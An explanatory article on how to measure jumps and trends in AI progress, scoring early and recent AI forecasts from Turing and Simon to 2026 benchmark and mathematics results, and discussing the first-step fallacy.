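# Jumps in AI progress and the work that early AI predictions underestimated

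## What counts as a jump and what the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines able to do what otherwise takes human thought. In the 1950s and 1960s, several of its founders expected machines as capable as people within a generation. That did not happen, and people have argued ever since about whether AI advances steadily, more and more slowly, or in sudden leaps. This matters in practice because people can correct mistakes as they appear if progress comes in small steps, but have little time to do so if it comes in a large, sudden one.

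The best-known form of the disagreement is about how AI will approach human level. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a digest of debates around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two camps. Gradualists, such as the researcher Paul Christiano, expect continuous progress. "Catastrophists", such as MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, expect an abrupt change of regime somewhere near human level. A more sceptical view, older than either, is that the easy part comes first and the rest gets harder and harder.

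### Three claims that can all be true

People often treat three claims about AI progress as rivals, though each is about something different. The first is that early forecasters underestimated the work that remained. One proposed reason is the first-step fallacy, which means treating early success as evidence that the same path leads to the final goal. The second is that AI research has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort or computing yields less improvement than the one before. The third is that capability can rise suddenly, overcoming a difficulty that had seemed likely to take decades.

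An invented example shows how a mistaken forecast, diminishing returns and a jump can all occur in the same field. The field starts at 0 points, aims for 100 and spends the same effort every year. It gains 10 points in the first year, and a forecaster predicts that it will reach 100 in year 10. The yearly gains then shrink to 8, 6, 4 and 2, which leaves the field at 30 after five years. In year 6 somebody finds a new method, and the score jumps by 25 points. Gains from the new method then shrink in the same way, to 8, 6, 4 and 2, so the field ends year 10 at 75, 25 points short of the forecast.

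If the leap is 60 points instead of 25, the field passes 100 in year 8, ahead of the forecast, even though the forecaster badly misjudged the only method anyone knew at the time. So a forecast can come true even if its reasoning was poor. Diminishing returns and underestimates of the remaining work can also occur separately. If the field had kept gaining 10 points a year but the goal had been at 200 points instead of 100, the forecaster would have underestimated the remaining work without any diminishing returns. And a forecaster who knew exactly how fast returns would diminish could have predicted the right date.

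Diminishing returns also do not imply a slowdown, which is easy to miss. The definition concerns improvement per unit of effort, and a graph of progress usually shows improvement per year. Suppose a score S rises by 5 points whenever computing C doubles:

S = S₀ + 5 · log₂(C / C₀)

Suppose the first 5-point gain takes 1 extra unit of computing, and each later one takes twice as much as the one before. A developer that doubles its computing every year still gains 5 points a year, and one that doubles it every six months gains 10. Diminishing returns will therefore slow progress only if effort stops growing fast enough to compensate.

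### The size of a jump

Calling progress "sudden" is not very useful without a number, and the usual way to quantify it comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies questions about the future of AI. The group defines a discontinuity, or jump, as progress on a measure that arrives in one step, well ahead of the past trend. The size of a jump is how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals.

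Take a series that gains 2 points a year, from 20 to 22, 24 and 26, and then reaches 36 a year later. The last step is worth 10 points. At 2 points a year that is five years of progress, so on the simplest count this is a five-year jump. But one year did pass, and 2 of the 10 points were due anyway. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* therefore subtracts the elapsed time:

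size of jump = (gain since the last measurement ÷ past gain per year) − years elapsed

That gives 5 − 1, a four-year jump. In the group's own example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five years, so the jump is 95 years.

The choice between four and five years matters more when measurements are far apart. Suppose nobody had checked the invented series for a decade, in which nine ordinary years added 18 points and the unusual one added 10. The total gain is 28 points, or 14 years of progress. The simple count now gives a 14-year jump for the same events, while the count with the subtraction still gives four years. The subtraction also has an odd consequence, which AI Impacts accepts. If a measure stays flat for a hundred years and then makes up all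 the missing progress at once, the jump has a size of zero, although someone who had watched the measure for that century would reasonably call it a jump.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it equals at least 100. The invented jump is too small to count. Ten years is a demanding threshold for AI because many measures are newer than that, so a step may fall far short of it and still surprise people in the field. The group separately classes a jump as "robust" if a researcher judges it to be a clear departure from an established trend. Some such filter is necessary because many plausible lines can be drawn through three or four noisy points, and it is unsurprising when the next point misses one of them.

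### Jumps, trend breaks and steep growth

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump when the rate changes. Growth can be steep without a jump or a trend break. The table compares invented examples.

| Year | Steady | Jump | Trend break | Steep growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 24 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| 3 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 35 |
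| 4 | 28 | 36 | 32 | 41 |
| 5 | 30 | 38 | 38 | 50 |
| 6 | 32 | 40 | 44 | 60 |

Over any long period, a modest trend break adds more than a large jump. After its jump, the series in the third column goes back to gaining 2 points a year, so it stays 8 points ahead of the steady series. The series with the trend break switches from gaining 2 points a year to gaining 6. Its first fast year adds less than the jump does, but it catches up with the jump series by year 5 and leads by a widening margin from year 6.

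The series in the last column grows by about 20 percent every year and ends far above the rest, although it follows the same rule from the first year to the last. Evidence against jumps is therefore not evidence for slow change. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since no spot on it is much higher than the spot a millimetre away, but is still too steep for most people to want to ski down. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with no break in the curve.

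Telling a jump from a trend break takes time. When the score reaches 36 in year 4, nobody can know whether it will be 38 or 46 in year 5. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts does not change the expected rate after one surprising point, but it generally starts a new trend after two in a row.

### How developers make and test a language model

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. Training gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve the output.

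The first stage is pretraining. Developers train the network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not tailored to any particular task.

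Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Developers may train it further on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can also come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the code works, so the model can make a huge number of attempts without a person grading each one.

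Reinforcement learning of this kind produced reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and answered "coffee bean". The extra steps require more computing every time someone uses the model.

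A developer can therefore spend computing power on pretraining, on reinforcement learning or when the model is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes how developers once relied largely on bigger pretraining runs and then got major gains from reinforcement learning. This matters for the argument about returns, because they can diminish for one kind of spending while another is still new and cheap. Having several kinds of spending also makes it hard to separate the causes of a gain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes that came within the same few months: more computing when the model is used, heavier reinforcement learning, and models that write out their steps.

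Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, most often the percentage solved. Benchmarks are convenient but flawed. The training data sometimes includes test questions, and many benchmarks cover only a narrow range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which models often do better on tests than in real work.

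### Why the verdict depends on the measure

The same events can contain a big jump, a small one or none, depending on what one plots and whether one uses raw numbers or logarithms. Suppose that a quantity doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and then goes to 128 the next year. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same space, the last step makes three years' worth of progress in one year, so it is a two-year jump. If one instead assumes a straight line through the raw numbers, the average past gain is 3.75 a year, and the same step is a jump of about 29 years. Even the ordinary next value, 32, would have arrived about three years early. AI Impacts found a real case in the sizes of Royal Navy ships, where all the jumps of more than ten years disappear if one expects a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential.

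Benchmark percentages are a harder case than ship size, where one can at least argue about which curve is natural. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about how fast AI is improving need a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of "better", as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of hotter, and that AI has no such scale. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. Suppose a new model solves 60 more of them than the last one did, a gain of 20 percentage points. Its mathematical ability may have risen sharply, or the 60 problems may have been similar and all required one skill that the earlier model lacked. The score is the same either way, so one has to look at the problems to find out.

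Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on how broad the measure is. Suppose ten skills each rise from 0 to 50 points in a single year, one skill per year. Anyone who follows one skill sees a large jump, while the average of the ten rises steadily by 5 points a year. Broad measures are not always smoother, however. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that a narrow trend can rise smoothly from below and overtake the record in a broader category, which suddenly changes the slope of the broad trend. And if a job needs all ten skills at once, the employer sees no benefit until the tenth year.

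Progress in the laboratory can also differ from progress in use. AI Impacts lists several ways to measure a machine that cleans cotton, among them the amount it can process per minute under perfect conditions, the amount a worker actually processes per day, and the cost of the product. An invention may jump on one of these measures and barely improve on another. Small technical steps can also produce a large practical one. Aeroplanes improved gradually in speed and range, but, as Grace explains, they could not compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly the whole distance. By then they were far faster than ships, so the record jumped. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly thought that AI models released in November 2025 were only incrementally better than their predecessors, yet felt that they had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which they could handle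 much harder coding problems.

Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on the time scale. A score that rises by 10 points in one year looks like a step on a yearly chart. On a monthly chart it may be a steep slope with a dozen data points, and on a chart of the whole century it may be hard to find.

With so much freedom to choose a measure, either side can usually find a graph that supports its view after the event. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky objects to the gradualists that progress may look smooth in retrospect, once one knows which measure to plot, even if it didn't look smooth beforehand. Claims of jumps have the same problem, since one can always construct a measure that has a jump. AI Impacts rules out such measures, and gives as an example the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries from a particular shop to one researcher's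 street. A forecast of smooth progress or of a jump can be properly tested only if the forecaster names the measure in advance.

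## Predictions checked against outcomes, from 1950 to 2026

In AI's first two decades, researchers often said when their predictions would come true, so we can check them. However, some of the most famous quotations differ from the original sources, and one may have been made up.

### What the founders predicted

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the first well-known forecast in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. Home computers had roughly that much memory, about 125 megabytes, in 2000, but programs took longer to play that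 well. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported five-minute tests in which interrogators took GPT-4.5, a model from OpenAI, for the human 73 percent of the time. Turing's forecast required only 30 percent, so an earlier program may have met it, but he was probably about two decades too optimistic.

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in a proposal that gave the field its name. They listed several problems, such as getting machines to use language and to improve themselves, and expected "a significant advance" on one or more of them if ten people worked together for two months. People sometimes cite the proposal as a promise to build a thinking machine in one summer, which overstates what it predicted. Even the actual prediction proved too optimistic.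 Half a century later McCarthy said that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". The remark appears in a review of early AI forecasts by Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up many of them in their original context for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". The prediction is usually dated to 1965, from his book *The Shape of Automation*, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But even if machines could do every job, people would still have a comparative advantage where the machines' lead was smallest. Simon did predict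 that machines would be able to do any human job, and by 1980 they could not.

In 1961 Minsky wrote cautiously that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime (he died in 2016). By 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He was wrong if a generation is 25 to 30 years, which puts the deadline in the 1990s.

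The mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly changed his prediction of when advanced AI would arrive. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until about 1972 to 1989. In 1962, based partly on a comparison with lizards, he estimated that machines would be able to tackle the hardest problems of science in 1978. In 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. That central date was 16 years later than his 1962 estimate.

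The most extreme of the famous predictions is also the least reliably sourced. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot in California. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives other reasons to doubt it. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months at a time. By another account, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said nobody had demonstrated anything for Darrach during his visit.

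Minsky's own version isn't well documented either. He later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing it is from 1981. It seems best to leave the *Life* quotation out of Minsky's score.

### How funders judged the field

Machine translation was the first area where a government checked the predictions. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machines might translate important kinds of text in several languages within five years, perhaps three. The US government funded a decade of research, then asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess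 it. In 1966 ALPAC wrote that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes.

ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had already had this argument at a panel discussion in 1961. McCarthy told him there that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false" because it ignored how fast the machines were changing. When Minsky offered bets on what a computer would eventually read, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

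In a similar review for Britain's Science Research Council, the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI had not delivered the impact its researchers had promised. Russell and Norvig write that the British government used his report as the basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities.

The promise of applications kept overall AI funding up from about 1975 to 1985, a decade the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called "boomtimes", and Britain restored its support in the 1980s. Histories of AI nonetheless often treat these two reports as the moment when the early optimism collapsed. The reports are good evidence that results had fallen behind promises when they were written, but much weaker evidence about how much work remained, which neither ALPAC nor Lighthill had a way to measure.

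### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Simon's predictions with his colleague Allen Newell are the best early ones to score because they are fairly specific and share a deadline. Simon presented them at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and the text was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He told the audience that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", though he admitted that successful programs were "still very few". His examples included a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that played a fair game of checkers and one that designed small electric motors. He extrapolated ten years ahead from these examples.

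| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true | Years late |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997 | 30 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 2026, or 1996 on a looser reading | 59 or 29 |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date | Unclear |
| Most theories in psychology are computer programs, or qualitative statements about such programs | Not yet | At least 59 |

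The chess prediction is the simplest to judge. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Deep Blue didn't take the title, which is open only to people, but Simon and Newell had allowed for that. They expected it to take ten years, and it took almost forty. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) adds that it took many doublings of computing power.

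The prediction about music has no clear test, because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics, or how many. Simon mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing and that a "competent judge" found the result interesting. In the 1990s listeners mistook pieces by David Cope's composing program for works by Bach, but that may not amount to critics accepting them. The prediction about psychology is nearly as vague. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give its full wording, in which theories can also consist of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs. Psychologists borrowed a great deal from computing, so a generous judge could read that clause very broadly, but most theories in psychology still don't fit it.

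Simon's prediction about a theorem is harder to judge, because "discover and prove" could mean that the computer has to think of the theorem as well as prove it. But earlier in the same talk he described his own program as able to "discover proofs" of theorems, so a machine that settles somebody else's conjecture should count. The 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map should not, because the computer did only the routine work. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised the argument and used the computer to work through the many cases.

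A better candidate is from 1996, when a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture by itself. The conjecture, which concerns the axioms of Boolean algebra (the algebra of true and false), had been open since the 1930s. It is hard to call the result "important", though, because little else in mathematics depended on it.

That doubt disappears in 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts OpenAI's announcement in May that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams calls it the first "somewhat famous" problem that such a model solved. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems,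 for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. In October, the company released 706 results at once. May is the most reasonable date for the prediction coming true, and the later results leave little room to dispute that it did.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these results came in November. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and it concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum

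ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This matters because the zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many primes there are up to x. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error in this estimate is never more than a constant times √x · log x.

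On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, so people could verify the proof before they understood it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, describes how they checked the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches the statement in Mathlib, and several separately written programs checked the raw proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

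Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports further checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein's draft guide in ordinary mathematical language is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove.

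The Riemann proof supports Simon and Newell's prediction more strongly on the importance of the theorem than on the machine's independence. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Alpöge as saying he found the proof "working with Claude". It is also uncertain how far ahead of people the machine was on this problem. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof that he wrote without AI, and according to Williams they are still working through it.

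The result looked sudden from the outside. On 12 August 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* in *Scientific American* reported that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis. The proof took another 100 days. That isn't enough to establish a jump, because a proof either exists or does not, and there are no earlier partial scores to compare the last step with.

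### How common the early optimism was

Simon and Minsky were famous but may not have been typical. Muehlhauser notes that most early publications on AI contain no forecast. Researchers who expected slow progress also had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, is the best example of a sceptic inside the field. In 1961 he suggested that translation and pattern recognition might require a different type of computer from any that existed. In 1963 he described a machine takeover as "a long way in the future", if it ever came.

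The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners for about 15 years, but hedged that it might be "10 or 500".

The one survey from the period dates from 1972, when Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. So only a minority expected human-level machines by 1992. But nearly six in ten gave a date no later than 2022, so optimism was still the more common error. The survey came near the end of the most hopeful period, and a poll in 1960 might have had different results.

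Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as possible within the next couple of decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. In 1984, researchers warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter". Hardly any experts gave a date for human-level AI during this long period, contrary to the common complaint that they have always put it twenty years away.

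Muehlhauser guesses that, had he looked into the question at the time, he might well have believed Simon and Minsky after less than 15 hours of reading and conversation, but would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He says he can't be sure, because he knows what happened later.

### A database of predictions and an error in it

The most cited study of the whole record is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). It used 257 predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the middle of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer if the source was a group of experts. A survey of dozens of people therefore counts as much as one journalist's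 prediction.

The predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. They clustered somewhat at 16 to 25 years ahead, the range given by 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 they labelled as non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's remaining lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death, so they rejected the idea.

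Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts did no differently from anyone else, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. An expert who built a model could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Good, were in both groups. Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, counted as "expert authority". Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

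Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. The "AGI" row in the table covers people who worked specifically on building artificial general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted 10–25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Each group contains so few predictions that the exact percentages mean little, but the order is plausible. People who had chosen to work on human-level AI expected it soonest. The wide disagreement and some of the clustering remain after the correction, but the claim that expertise makes no difference no longer holds.

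Another problem is that most of the sample comes from a few sources. After removing some entries, Muehlhauser sorted the 65 individual forecasts in an edited version of the collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992. The people who compiled the collection moved in the same circles as many of the futurists, so a search that started elsewhere might have found a different mix of forecasts.

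Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished work that needs only effort and money, which people can schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new insight. Their example of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought nobody could usefully predict when that would happen.

### Forecasts since 2015

Researchers who came after AI's founders also predicted advances too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. Hinton later said he had been thinking only of reading images, which is one part of a radiologist's job, and conceded that his timing was wrong.

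But underestimates of AI progress were becoming common. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The forecasters' central estimate was 13 percent by June 2022 and about 50 percent by 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50 percent in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast.

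In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at about 9 percent and the superforecasters at about 2 percent. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

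Todd (2026) made the fullest recent comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scoring his own forecasts and those of several groups against outcomes from the preceding 18 months. The table compares some of his results with one from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), where the forecasts overestimated progress. The time horizon in the fourth row is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

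| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competition programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | Survey respondents: 88% by end of 2025 | 81% |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
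| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most on the first two rows, but actual progress was still much faster than he expected. By his count, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, and events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd and most others were right, however, to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

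Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI surpasses people at everything within about three years. They divided the actual pace on each measure by the predicted pace, so 1 means on schedule. The overall figure was about 0.65 in February 2026, and they raised it to about 0.75 by July. SWE-bench Verified was one of the slowest measures. The scenario predicted that the top score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5, less than a fifth of the expected gain. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. They were grading their own work, but the predictions were numerical, which left them little freedom. The scenario, which many readers took for science fiction, overestimated the pace of progress by much less than Simon and Newell did for chess.

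Mathematics surprised forecasters the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, was about 2054. Todd gave a 7 percent chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Panels closer to the subject expected it sooner, but still later than it happened. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and others, reported that 339 experts gave a median 60 percent chance by 2040. Even after the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, superforecasters gave only a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

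These questions had different criteria. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* records that the expert panel asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem, which the Riemann proof clearly meets. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required an AI "operating independently" and a proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof would not settle that question, because Alpöge guided it and no journal has printed it.

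Forecasts of measurable skills no longer show the bias of the 1960s, and since 2021 they have usually been too low. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of missed forecasts suggests, because most of the misses in the table cover the same 18 months and may well share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. If progress had slowed, those forecasts could all have been too high.

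### How famous quotations distort the record

On 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger listed five settled predictions, one of which had come true. Seven weeks later, Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Both can be right because they sampled different predictions. The ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions, which tend to be extreme, such as Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd looked mainly at people who had answered a fixed list of questions, whether or not their answers were interesting.

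The record of older forecasts also favors bold predictions. Of the 67 people in Michie's survey, about 18 expected human-level machines within 20 years, and about 28 expected them to take more than 50. A journalist in 1972 could have filled an article with the boldest answers and left out the less newsworthy ones. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two effects of this kind. Optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts, and publishers are more likely to print optimistic predictions. Later, people are more likely to repeat a confident prediction that failed than Shannon's remark that something would take a long time, because the failure makes a better anecdote.

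Vague wording also lets graders disagree about the same events. The ledger lists Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. *AI 2027* described coding AIs functioning "more like employees" that year, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the passage fairly accurate.

Until human-level AI exists, predictions of when it will arrive can only be shown to be too early, however accurate forecasters are on the whole. A prediction of AI by 1980 fails once that year passes without it, while a prediction of 2150 can turn out too late only if AI arrives first. This affects Armstrong and Sotala's finding that the dates in 15 failed predictions looked much like those in the others. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so those 15 could only have failed by being too early. Benchmarks and open mathematical problems are fairer tests in this respect, because once an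 AI has solved one, forecasts of when it would do so can prove too early or too late.

These questions are also easier to define, so a good or bad record on them is limited evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has few resolved forecasts to judge its methods by. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Changing only how the question is framed can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

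## Why early researchers misjudged the work that remained

Many of the failed forecasts from AI's first two decades started from programs that worked. Simon and Newell extrapolated from theirs, and so did Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems from school geometry. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that few experts would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one such theorem, came 63 years after that deadline.

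### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel identified the mistake in a 1960 survey of machine translation. Researchers had quickly solved a large number of problems, and many of them concluded that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Bar-Hillel called this reasoning the first-step fallacy.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extended the complaint to the whole field. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a recurrent pattern of early success on easy tasks, followed by diminishing returns and disappointment. He mocked two researchers who had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. His brother Stuart,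 an engineer, later changed the man in the example to a monkey. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes that version from a 2012 article by Hubert Dreyfus.

Steady progress in early AI research didn't show whether the same methods could reach the researchers' goals. A monkey climbing a tree also gets steadily closer to the moon, and a graph of its height wouldn't show that the tree ends. To judge how much work remained, researchers needed to understand the limits of their methods.

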